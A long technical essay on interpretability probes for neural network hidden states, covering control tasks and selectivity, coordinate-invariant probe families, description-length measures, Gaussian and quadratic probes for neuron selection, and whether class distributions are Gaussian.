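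| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real tags. On the random tags, the large MLP scores more than 20 points higher than the ordinary linear probe, so its 0.1-point lead on the real tags could easily come from memorisation. The linear probe also memorises a good deal, since it gets 71.2% of the random tags right.

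The number of weights explains only part of the difference in control accuracy. ELMo's hidden states have 1,024 coordinates, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the large MLP about 1.07 million. But the smaller linear probe and the smaller MLP have 10,690 weights each. Both reduce the hidden state to ten weighted sums and compute 45 scores from them. They differ only in that the MLP sets negative sums to zero before computing the scores, and its control accuracy is 80.6%, compared with 64.0% for the linear probe.

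Hewitt and Liang also found that dropout, the most popular way of restraining MLP probes, did not reliably increase selectivity. Dropout switches off random units during training to stop a network from fitting its training data much better than new data. With dropout, the large MLP's control accuracy rose slightly, to 93.4%. This makes sense because a memorised word tag is also correct on the test sentences, so memorising tags does not create the gap between training and test accuracy that dropout is meant to reduce. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and penalties on large weights did increase selectivity, but only at well-chosen settings.

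Selectivity is harder to interpret when the flexible probe is clearly more accurate. In a second task, the probe had to identify the word that each word depends on grammatically. An MLP had an accuracy of 92.3% and a selectivity of −0.7, while a simpler probe that multiplies pairs of hidden states had an accuracy of 89.0% and a selectivity of 6.6. The MLP's extra 3.3 points of accuracy may reflect grammatical information that the simpler probe cannot extract, or the MLP's own learning. The control task shows that the second explanation is possible, but not that it is true.

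### What counts as a good control

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied the method to 25 language models, up to Llama 3.1 8B, and six languages. Linear probes were generally more selective than MLPs with 64 hidden units. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection (whether a word is plural, past tense and so on). It was close to zero for the lexeme (the base form that "walk" and "walked" share), even though linear probes reached accuracies of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers of the English models. Li and Subramani conclude that these probes rely mostly on surface correlations. But the word form largely determines the lexeme, so the real task is close to memorising one label per word. We should therefore expect selectivity near zero even if the model represents lexemes well.

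Control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe's capacity, because words are easier to recognise from some hidden states than from others. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), and they suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Selectivity conflicts more sharply with other measures in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose method prompts the language model instead of attaching a classifier. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. By selectivity it would be the least trustworthy of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite ranking.

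Researchers working on other data have to decide what a probe might exploit and design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would let the model recover the answer. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among hidden states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

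Shuffled labels do not always test memorisation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control that exchanges the labels of whole sequences. On a parity task, the control probes stay within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline, while the real ones reach at least 99.97%. This is good evidence that position does not explain the score. But a memorised label helps little on a new sequence, so even a very flexible probe would score near the baseline on this control. The same would happen if one gave random labels to the individual city statements in the experiment by Poulis and colleagues. To measure memorisation, one would have to attach the random label to something that recurs, such as the country.

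### Successes and failures

A good MLP can decode anything a linear probe can, so a success is more informative when the probe is weaker, while the opposite is true of a failure.

*The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) uses strong probes to support a negative finding. Linear probes on the image model DINOv3 made larger errors on intense cases than on moderate ones. An MLP and a small transformer, used as probes on the same features, showed the same decline, which suggests that the features themselves separate the intense cases poorly. The linear probes' errors alone would not have shown this, because the features could have encoded the information nonlinearly.

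Many researchers use a linear probe for their main results and an MLP as a check. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions, including a rise over layers 1 to 20 of one model and a decline over layers 21 to 28. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), linear and nonlinear probes for an opponent's type both became less accurate as the inference took more steps, with the largest drop between one step and two. Such checks support claims about trends across layers or conditions more than claims about the absolute amount of information, on which the two kinds of probe differ.

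A weak probe's failure can also be useful because it can lead researchers to look for a simpler description, such as "mine" and "yours" in the Othello example. An MLP can work out a piece's color from who owns it and whose turn it is, so a researcher who used only MLPs would have had less reason to look for the better labels.

### Same outputs, different coordinates

Control tasks measure how flexible a probe is. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) instead derive which functions a probe should be able to compute. They start from the fact that two networks can produce the same outputs while storing their hidden states in different coordinates.

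At its last step, a language model multiplies the final hidden state $h(x)$ of an input $x$ by a matrix $\Lambda$ with one row per token, which gives a score for each possible next token. Suppose that a second model, with hidden states $h_*(x)$ of the same dimension $d$ and matrix $\Lambda_*$, gives the same scores for every input:

$$\Lambda_* h_*(x) = \Lambda h(x).$$

Suppose also that the hidden states span all $d$ dimensions and that both matrices have rank $d$. One can then pick $d$ linearly independent rows of $\Lambda$ and collect them in an invertible square matrix $L$. The matching rows of $\Lambda_*$ turn out to be independent too and form an invertible matrix $L_*$. Restricting the equation to these rows gives $L_* h_*(x) = L h(x)$, and therefore

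$$h_*(x) = L_*^{-1} L\, h(x).$$

The matrix $L_*^{-1}L$ is the same for every input, so the two sets of hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map. If each token's score also includes a constant, the constants can compensate for a shift of the hidden states, and the relation becomes an affine map, $h_* = Ah + b$. Lee and Kondor also prove that if the scores only nearly agree, some linear map still nearly aligns the hidden states, unless $\Lambda$ is nearly zero along some direction.

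They conclude that a probe's success should not depend on which of these equivalent coordinate systems training happened to produce. If a family of probes contains a function of the old coordinates, it should also contain the function that gives every input the same score in the new ones. To keep the probe shallow, they also require the family to consist of all weighted sums of some fixed, finite list of continuous functions. They prove that, apart from the trivial family containing only the zero function, the only families that meet both requirements are the sets of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 gives the full quadratic probes.

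One coordinate is enough to see why other functions fail. Substituting $ah + b$ for $h$ in $h^2$ gives

$$a^2h^2 + 2abh + b^2,$$

which is still a polynomial of degree 2. Stretching the coordinate in $\sin h$ gives $\sin 2h$, $\sin 3h$ and so on, and no finite list of functions can produce all of them as weighted sums. The function $|h|$ has the same problem when the coordinate shifts, because every shift puts the kink in a new place.

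The theorem does not show that polynomials are the only sensible probes. An MLP with ten hidden units keeps that form after an affine change of coordinates, because its first layer can absorb the change. Such MLPs fail the second requirement because the sum of two of them generally needs twenty hidden units. The argument against MLPs therefore depends on Lee and Kondor's definition of "shallow", not on the symmetry. The symmetry does count against probes that treat individual coordinates as special.

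### Which Gaussian probes depend on the coordinates?

LDA and logistic probes compute linear functions and QDA computes full quadratic ones, so all three belong to stable families. Naive Bayes with separate variances for each class does not, because its log-odds leave out the products of coordinates. If one rotates the axes by 45 degrees, with $u_1 = (h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $u_2 = (h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$, then

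$$h_1^2 = \tfrac12 u_1^2 + u_1u_2 + \tfrac12 u_2^2.$$

The product $u_1u_2$ appears, and naive Bayes cannot represent it in the new coordinates.

Naive Bayes with shared variances always gives a linear function, but which one depends on the coordinates. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, its AUROC was 0.92, against 0.99 for LDA. Rotating the same points by 45 degrees adds no information, but it makes the coordinates uncorrelated within each class, so naive Bayes coincides with LDA and its AUROC rises to 0.99. The difference-of-means direction gives the same scores after a rotation, but not after a stretch.

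Plain LDA passes a stronger test, because refitting it in new coordinates gives every input the same score. Under $h \mapsto Ah + b$, the mean difference $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ becomes $A\delta$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$. The new weights are

$$w_* = (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}A\delta = (A^\top)^{-1}w,$$

so $w_*^\top A h = w^\top h$, and the constant in the LDA formula compensates for the shift $b$. Shrinkage breaks this equality, because adding $\lambda I$ to the covariance treats all directions of the current coordinate system alike. A penalty on $\lVert w\rVert^2$ has the same effect on logistic regression. With 4,096 dimensions and a thousand examples, some such measure is unavoidable, so the probes that researchers use in practice all depend on the coordinates to some extent.

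Lee and Kondor's measurements suggest that this dependence is often small. They reduced the hidden states of Pythia-70m, a small language model, to 29 coordinates, applied 20 random affine maps and refitted each probe after each map. The standard deviation of AUROC across coordinate systems was 0.0008 for linear probes, 0.0040 for full quadratic probes and 0.0030 for quadratic probes without products. An MLP of similar size varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The quadratic probe without products varied less than the full quadratic probe, even though it belongs to the unstable family. When the probe is refitted, regularisation and optimisation evidently matter as much as theoretical stability.

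The exact symmetry also holds only at the final layer. Lee and Kondor note that middle layers, where many truth probes work best, may have different or only approximate symmetries. For those layers, the theorem gives a reason to choose a particular probe but doesn't prove that it is the right one.

### When does a quadratic probe help?

The theorem allows quadratic probes, but they are not always more accurate than linear ones. Lee and Kondor trained probes to tell singular words from plural ones using the hidden states of Pythia-70m, which have 512 coordinates. A linear probe with 513 parameters reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.919 after 38 seconds of training. A full quadratic probe with 131,841 parameters reached 0.917 after 44 minutes.

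In a second experiment, the probe received the hidden states of a subject and a verb and had to predict whether the two agree in number. This target requires multiplication. If $s$ and $v$ are $+1$ for plural and $-1$ for singular, the words agree when $sv = 1$, and no weighted sum of $s$ and $v$ separates agreement from disagreement. Using three sizes of Pythia model, Lee and Kondor first applied 30 linear probes for grammatical properties to each word, then fitted three further probes to the resulting 60 scores.

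| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The rank-1 quadratic probe multiplies one weighted sum by another and adds a linear term. It beats the linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points. The full quadratic probe could represent the same function, but it has 1,830 features and only 4,000 training pairs. Its AUROC is at least 0.995 on the training pairs and much lower on new ones.

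The gain is large, but the experiment's design limits what the gain shows about the network. Lee and Kondor paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence, to avoid giving the probe clues about which sentence a word came from. The network therefore never processed the two words together and cannot have computed whether they agree. It supplied whether each word was singular or plural, and the quadratic probe did the comparison. The experiment shows that quadratic probes can combine readable features efficiently, but it also illustrates the worry behind control tasks, since a simple and theoretically well-motivated probe solved part of the task itself.

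### A probe that one can inspect

Another advantage of Gaussian probes over MLPs is that a formula gives their weights, so fitting LDA involves no random starting point and no decision about when to stop training. For MLPs, such choices can change the conclusion. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained the same MLP probe on two layers of ELMo with different random seeds. The first layer scored higher with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%), and the second scored higher with another (97.48% to 97.38%). A penalised logistic probe also has a single best solution, but software has to search for it.

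The formula also helps explain each weight. The means and covariance show whether a coordinate differs between the classes or only helps cancel noise in another coordinate, while the weights of a logistic probe do not distinguish these cases. The fitted Gaussians also predict the AUROC and the spread of scores in each class. If held-out data clearly differ from either prediction, the model of the classes is wrong somewhere.

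A simple probe's transparency has limits. Nobody can read a covariance matrix with millions of entries, so in practice researchers look at a few principal axes or at the spread along the probe's direction. The formula also explains only the probe's decisions, and researchers need causal tests to explain the decisions of the network.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a hidden state $h$ and a label $y$,

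$$I(y;h) = H(y) - H(y \mid h),$$

where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(y \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. A probe's cross-entropy loss exceeds $H(y \mid h)$ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so subtracting the loss from $H(y)$ gives a lower bound on the information. The better the probe, the tighter the bound, so on this definition a researcher should always use the best probe available.

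"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" reports results from deep MLP probes fitted to BERT, a language model, in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so the hidden states contain at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A probe on fastText vectors, which assign each word a fixed vector regardless of its sentence, had a loss of 0.39 bits, so the estimated gain from context was only 0.16 bits. The estimated gain was positive in five of the eleven languages and slightly negative in the other six. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's hidden state in principle identifies the word and hence its fastText vector, so even these deep probes had failed to extract all the information in the hidden states.

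Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. No probe can do better on the random-tag task than a lookup table, so selectivity penalises probes that memorise well. But knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, such as what words mean. Random tags also remove ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere.

One of their results undermines their definition as a way to study networks. If BERT gives different hidden states to different sentences, which is almost certain, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its hidden states. The hidden states then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same is true of an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct. A perfect probe would therefore measure how predictable a language's grammar is from its sentences, and the result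 would be the same for every such network.

Pimentel and colleagues ask how much information a representation contains, while those who prefer linear probes ask whether that information is simply arranged. Someone who only wants accurate predictions, such as for a monitor that flags harmful requests, has a practical reason to use the strongest probe that works on new data. Someone who wants to know what a layer has contributed needs to restrict the probe, because an unrestricted one could recover the same information from every layer of a lossless network. Pimentel and colleagues accept this second aim, which they call "ease of extraction", but point out that counting a probe's layers is a poor way to measure it.

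Saurez and colleagues give a reason to use linear functions in particular to measure how easily information can be extracted. In a transformer, the step that turns the final hidden state into token scores is linear, and so is the step by which an attention head copies information from one token to another. They prove that a feature read through such a step must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. In their modular division experiment, a nonlinear output stage removed this constraint, but the network still arranged the numbers in a circle in some training runs, and in those runs a linear probe succeeded too. But the theorem assumes that the network reads the feature linearly. Transformers also contain MLP layers, which can use information in curved arrangements, so a linear probe may miss information that the next layer can read.

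### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov measured ease of extraction in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label $y_i$ the probability $p(y_i \mid h_i)$, a code exists that sends the label in $-\log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$ bits. This is almost zero when the probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0. But Bob does not have the probe at first, so the total must also include the bits needed to send it to him.

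The online code covers that cost indirectly. Alice sends a small first block of $t_1$ labels without a probe. Both then fit the same probe to that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next, larger block. They refit on everything sent so far and continue until she has sent all the labels. With $K$ classes and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

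where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose a probe does no better than guessing on a set of 1,116 true or false statements until it has seen 100 of them, then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. Encoding the first 100 labels takes 1 bit each and the rest take about 0.0145 bits each, for a total of about 115 bits. If the probe needs 600 examples to reach the same quality on a second property, the total is about 607 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but the second property is much harder to extract.

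A second version, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses more bits for weights that need high precision. Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a type of probe with very low selectivity. The table gives results for the variational code in thousands of bits; results for the online code were similar. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before any context is added.

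| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags take 64% more bits to encode. At layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, while the code lengths differ by a factor of more than five. The variational code also removes units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs at layer 0, accuracy led to the wrong conclusion in eight and code length in none.

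Description length thus lets a researcher use a flexible probe while accounting for how much the probe itself contributes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* uses an online code to do this, alongside its comparison of linear and nonlinear probes. The measure still depends on the family of probes that Alice and Bob agree on. If a label is the product of two readable features, as in the agreement experiment, a linear probe will need a long code for it regardless of the amount of training data, while a rank-1 quadratic probe may learn it from few examples. A researcher can compare code lengths across several families. LDA and QDA are convenient for this because each refit only requires updating means and covariances.

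## What has a Gaussian probe shown about word representations?

A good probe score shows that a hidden state encodes a property, but not whether the information sits in a few coordinates (called neurons in this literature) or is spread over hundreds. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) used a Gaussian probe to find how few neurons are enough to recover a grammatical attribute such as tense, number or case. They studied two kinds of word representation: fastText's fixed vectors, which have 300 coordinates, and the final layer of multilingual BERT, which has 768.

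Both models are now outdated, and we can infer little about current language models from their neuron counts. The method is still worth understanding because any Gaussian probe can fail in the same ways.

### One fit for every subset of neurons

There are about $10^{79}$ ways to choose 50 of BERT's 768 neurons, too many to test. A greedy search tests far fewer. It starts with the neuron that performs best alone, then repeatedly adds the one that performs best together with those already chosen. Reaching 50 neurons still means evaluating 37,175 subsets, and a logistic probe or an MLP would need separate training for each.

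Deleting weights from a probe fitted to all the neurons can't replace the retraining, because each weight depends on which other coordinates the probe can use. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, LDA's weights were 5.6 and −4.4. The correct weight is 2 if only the first coordinate is available, and 0 if only the second is available, because the second coordinate's mean is the same in both classes.

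A Gaussian distribution avoids this problem. If the hidden states of words with value $v$ (say, past tense) are Gaussian with mean $\mu_v$ and covariance $\Sigma_v$, then any subset $C$ of their coordinates is Gaussian too:

$$h_C \mid v \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_{v,C},\ \Sigma_{v,CC}\big).$$

$\mu_{v,C}$ contains the entries of the mean that belong to $C$, and $\Sigma_{v,CC}$ contains the matching rows and columns of the covariance matrix. In the two-coordinate example, deleting the second row and column leaves a variance of 1 and a mean difference of 2, which gives the correct weight of 2. A single fit therefore provides a probe for every subset. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call such a probe decomposable. Their probe gives each value its own covariance, so it is a QDA probe.

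They also chose a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. That makes it a reasonable default when nothing else is known about the data, but real hidden states may still not be Gaussian.

### The prior

For BERT, each value's mean and covariance contain 296,064 numbers, and some values had few examples. The Irish training data, for instance, contained 327 feminine words, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the representations, so their sample covariance has no inverse.

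Torroba Hennigen and colleagues handled this with a Gaussian–inverse-Wishart prior. This is a probability distribution over possible means and covariance matrices, and it acts like a set of imaginary observations added to the real ones. They combined it with the data and used the most probable mean and covariance. With their settings, and leaving out one negligible term, the estimate for a value with $N$ training words and sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ is

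$$\Sigma_v \approx \frac{N\hat\Sigma + \Lambda_0}{N + 2d + 4},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\Lambda_0$ is a diagonal matrix containing the variance of each neuron. Adding $\Lambda_0$ makes the matrix invertible. It is a very light form of shrinkage towards uncorrelated neurons, because $\Lambda_0$ counts for about as much as one extra word.

The denominator also makes the estimated variances too small, especially when there are few training words. With 8,129 training words, as for the English present tense, they are about 84% of the sample variances, but with the 327 Irish feminine words they are only about 18%. The fitted Gaussian is then far too narrow, squared Mahalanobis distances are nearly six times too large, and the probe will tend to be overconfident even if the hidden states are Gaussian. A probe for a small subset of dimensions has the same problem, because it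 takes its rows and columns from the same covariance matrix.

### Selecting and scoring neurons

At each step, the greedy search added the neuron that most increased the log-likelihood of the correct values on validation data, stopping at 50 neurons. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then scored the selected sets on separate test data.

Their main score was based on a lower bound on mutual information like the one Pimentel and colleagues use. They subtracted the probe's cross-entropy loss from the attribute's entropy, then divided by the entropy, so 0 means the probe gives no information about the attribute and 1 means it removes all uncertainty. They preferred this score to accuracy, which can be high even when a probe has learned nothing. On Latin, the probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common value would have done equally well, and the information score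 was roughly zero.

### About 10 neurons for fastText and 35 for BERT

Averaged over 36 languages and all the attributes tested, results improved little beyond about 10 neurons for fastText and about 35 for BERT. With only two neurons, fastText scored 0.306, about twice BERT's score. At 50 neurons, the gap had shrunk to 0.053. Accuracy with 50 neurons was almost the same as with the full vector.

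There were exceptions. In the Indic languages, BERT's best two neurons contained more information than fastText's. With 50 neurons, fastText scored higher for most attributes, but BERT scored higher for animacy, gender and number. In English, two BERT neurons were enough to separate most present-tense verbs from past-tense ones.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that fastText concentrates grammatical information in fewer neurons than BERT does. The difference looks smaller as a share of the vector, at 3.3% of fastText's coordinates and 4.6% of BERT's. The counts also depend on the coordinate system. Rotating the hidden states could put everything a linear probe uses for tense into a single coordinate without changing the information in those states. The figure of about 35 neurons for BERT therefore describes BERT's own axes, and it is interesting only if those axes have a special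 role in the network's computation.

### When adding neurons lowers the estimate

The Gaussian assumption sometimes made the probe miss informative neurons. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two fastText coordinates that together help distinguish singular from plural in Portuguese but are clearly not jointly Gaussian. The Gaussian probe did not pick out this pair. The researchers found it by instead fitting a mixture of a Gaussian and a Cauchy distribution, which allows for extreme values.

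A second symptom was that the estimates of mutual information for grammatical case, plotted for five languages, began to fall after a certain number of neurons. True mutual information can't fall when neurons are added, because the new ones can be ignored. But the probe has to include every added neuron in its density, and a badly modelled neuron can spoil predictions that were good without it.

Overconfidence can make the information estimate negative even when a probe is 95% accurate. Suppose an attribute has two equally common values, so its entropy is 1 bit. For 95% of words, the probe gives the correct value a probability of almost 1, so the loss is close to zero. For the other 5%, it gives the correct value a probability of one in a billion, so the loss is about 30 bits per word. The average loss is then about 1.5 bits, and the information estimate is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 bits.

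Apart from sampling error in the test data, the estimate is still a lower bound, because a bad model can only raise the probe's expected loss, which lowers the estimate. For each set of neurons, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also reported the highest estimate that any of its subsets had reached, which is valid because a set contains at least as much information as any of its subsets. The finding that a few neurons contain a lot of information therefore holds even though the Gaussian assumption fails. The claim that BERT needs about 35 neurons is weaker, since a better model might have found a smaller set that does as well.

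### A probe trained on random subsets

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, found a way to get a probe for every subset without assuming any distribution for the hidden states. They train one linear probe while repeatedly switching off random sets of neurons by setting them to zero, so that a single set of weights has to work for many subsets. Formally, the subset $C$ is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that the model averages over:

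$$p_\theta(v \mid h) = \sum_{C} p_\theta(v \mid C, h)\, p(C).$$

The sum has $2^{768}$ terms for BERT, so they maximise a lower bound on the likelihood instead, using five sampled subsets to estimate each training step. They also learn which neurons to sample more often. The better of their two versions first picks the subset size at random, then picks the neurons.

They compared the probes on 29 combinations of language and attribute, using 100 random subsets of BERT's neurons at each subset size. The table gives the results for the better version. The second column shows how often that version's information score was higher than the Gaussian probe's.

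| Neurons | Latent-variable probe ahead | Information, latent-variable | Information, Gaussian | Accuracy, latent-variable | Accuracy, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.04 | −0.15 | 66% | 69% |
| 50 | 58% | 0.18 | −1.20 | 73% | 80% |
| 100 | 70% | 0.31 | −3.97 | 78% | 84% |
| 250 | 99% | 0.54 | −61.70 | 86% | 88% |
| 500 | 100% | 0.69 | −413.80 | 92% | 88% |

The Gaussian probe is more accurate up to 250 neurons, but its average information score is negative at every subset size. It usually predicts the right value, but when it is wrong, it assigns extremely high probability to the wrong value. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that it does well on small subsets because its decision boundary can curve, and they take the falling scores to confirm that some neurons do not fit the Gaussian assumption.

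The comparison alone can't establish that explanation. The study included any value with at least 20 occurrences, so some covariance matrices were probably estimated from far fewer words than there are neurons. A Gaussian probe fitted to so few examples would be severely overconfident even on perfectly Gaussian data. One could separate the two causes by drawing artificial hidden states from the fitted Gaussians, refitting the probe to equally small samples of them, and checking whether its scores collapse in the same way.

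The latent-variable probe also loses a good deal of information by sharing one set of weights across subsets. On six of the combinations, probes retrained from scratch for every subset averaged 0.36 with 50 neurons, against 0.21 for the latent-variable probe. When each method was used to select neurons greedily, instead of being given random ones, the Gaussian probe scored slightly higher on small sets, so it held up fairly well for its original purpose of finding a few informative neurons.

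### Are the selected neurons the right ones?

A probe's accuracy on the neurons it selects depends on both how well it ranks neurons and how well it classifies. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared the Gaussian probe with a linear probe, based on *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), that ranks neurons by the size of their weights. They separated ranking from classification by giving each probe the other's ranking. They also introduced Probeless, a simple method that ranks neurons by the difference between their class means. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

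In some combinations, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random neurons, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear probe was with the neurons it ranked highest. In others, the Gaussian probe did worse than always guessing the most common value. Accuracy in these cases depended more on the classifier than on the neurons. The Gaussian probe was also less selective than the linear one on Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, so part of its accuracy may come from memorising words.

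The linear probe was more accurate with small sets of neurons chosen by the Gaussian method than with small sets it chose itself, but for large sets the linear ranking was better. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian method may do worse on large sets because its greedy search becomes more likely to miss the best combination as the set grows, and because it passes over informative neurons whose activations are not Gaussian.

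They also tested whether BERT uses the selected neurons. They shifted the neurons' activations from the mean for one value, such as present tense, towards the mean for another, and checked whether the predicted word changed to match, for example from "makes" to "made". For English tense in the last layer, the share of words that changed as intended levelled off at 51% with 60 neurons from the linear ranking, 46% with 30 from Probeless and 41% with 120 from the Gaussian ranking. In most of the combinations tested on BERT, though, Probeless did best and the Gaussian ranking did worst.

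This test favours Probeless because it moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and Probeless ranks neurons by that difference. A neuron that only helps to cancel noise, like the second coordinate in the earlier example, would hardly move. The result still shows that the neurons most useful to a probe need not be the best for changing the model's output.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared six neuron rankings by how much their top neurons overlapped. On parts of speech in BERT, the Gaussian ranking had the lowest average overlap with the others, 0.086. Probeless had the highest, 0.269, and random choice gave 0.021. But agreement is weak evidence of correctness, since three of the six rankings come from linear probes that differ only in their penalty on the weights. The Gaussian ranking may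 also overlap less because its greedy search tends to skip neurons that repeat information it already has, while the other methods may rank both copies highly.

Redundancy among neurons makes it hard to identify a unique set for a property. Fan and colleagues found that a linear classifier reached 92% accuracy with 100 random BERT neurons, compared with 95–98% for 100 selected ones. Still, some neurons seem to play similar roles across languages. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues applied the latent-variable probe to 43 languages, with no word stems shared between training and test data. On average, two languages shared about 20% of their top 50 neurons for an attribute, compared with the roughly 6.5% expected for two random sets of 50 from BERT's 768.

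### Gaussian probes of newer models

Selecting neurons also works on more recent models, in this case with a logistic probe instead of a Gaussian one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a logistic probe with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and applied it to the combined hidden states of all layers in Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. About 10 neurons were enough to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences fairly well. Random sets of the same size also carried some of the signal, but the selected neurons did clearly better when the sets were very small.

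Recent Gaussian probes mostly use the whole activation vector and heavy regularisation. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) distinguishes human-written from machine-written text with an LDA probe on activations averaged over each text, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies a family of shrunken LDA directions and uses the LDA direction as a stand-in for the probes that researchers use in practice. Both papers assume that the classes share a covariance, so their probes have linear boundaries, unlike the curved boundary of the 2020 probe.

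Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, use probes with curved decision boundaries. One version is a QDA probe with shrunken covariances, and another is a quadratic probe trained directly, with a limit on its rank. The directly trained quadratic probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with 88.9% to 94.7% accuracy, depending on rank, compared with 92.9% for a linear probe. The linear probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.997.

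The quadratic probes made more difference when Zhu and Khalili used them to change a model's behaviour. A linear probe pushes every hidden state in the same direction, while a quadratic probe pushes each one in a direction that depends on where it lies relative to the two clouds. In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the QDA probe increased the model's preference for the sycophantic answer by 0.033, compared with 0.005 for a linear probe. When the probes were used to reduce that preference, the QDA probe lowered it by 0.056 and the linear probe by 0.036.

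## Do the features of real networks have Gaussian class shapes?

The Gaussian probe of BERT was badly overconfident, and the cause could have been too few examples, non-Gaussian neurons or both. Studies of other networks show more clearly that the classes examined are often far from Gaussian in their full space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. But the same classes can look close to Gaussian along a single direction, which is all a linear probe uses.

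### Whole clouds and single directions

A class is jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of its coordinates, $w^\top h$, follows a normal distribution. Such a sum is also called a projection onto the direction $w$. Requiring most projections to be normal, or just the one that a particular probe computes, is a much weaker condition.

Suppose a class consists of two equal clumps in 4,096 dimensions, each a spherical Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 10 apart. A histogram along the line through the centres has two separate peaks. But a random direction is almost perpendicular to that line. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, so along a random direction the centres are only about 0.16 apart and the histogram looks like a single normal curve.

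Diaconis and Freedman proved a general version of this in 1984. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) interprets their result to mean that if many high-dimensional data vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly orthogonal, most of their one-dimensional projections are close to Gaussian, whatever structure the data have. The effect resembles the central limit theorem, because a random projection sums thousands of coordinates, none of which dominates. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) uses this effect to explain why a Gaussian often fits data with one to three dimensions well but very rarely fits high-dimensional data.

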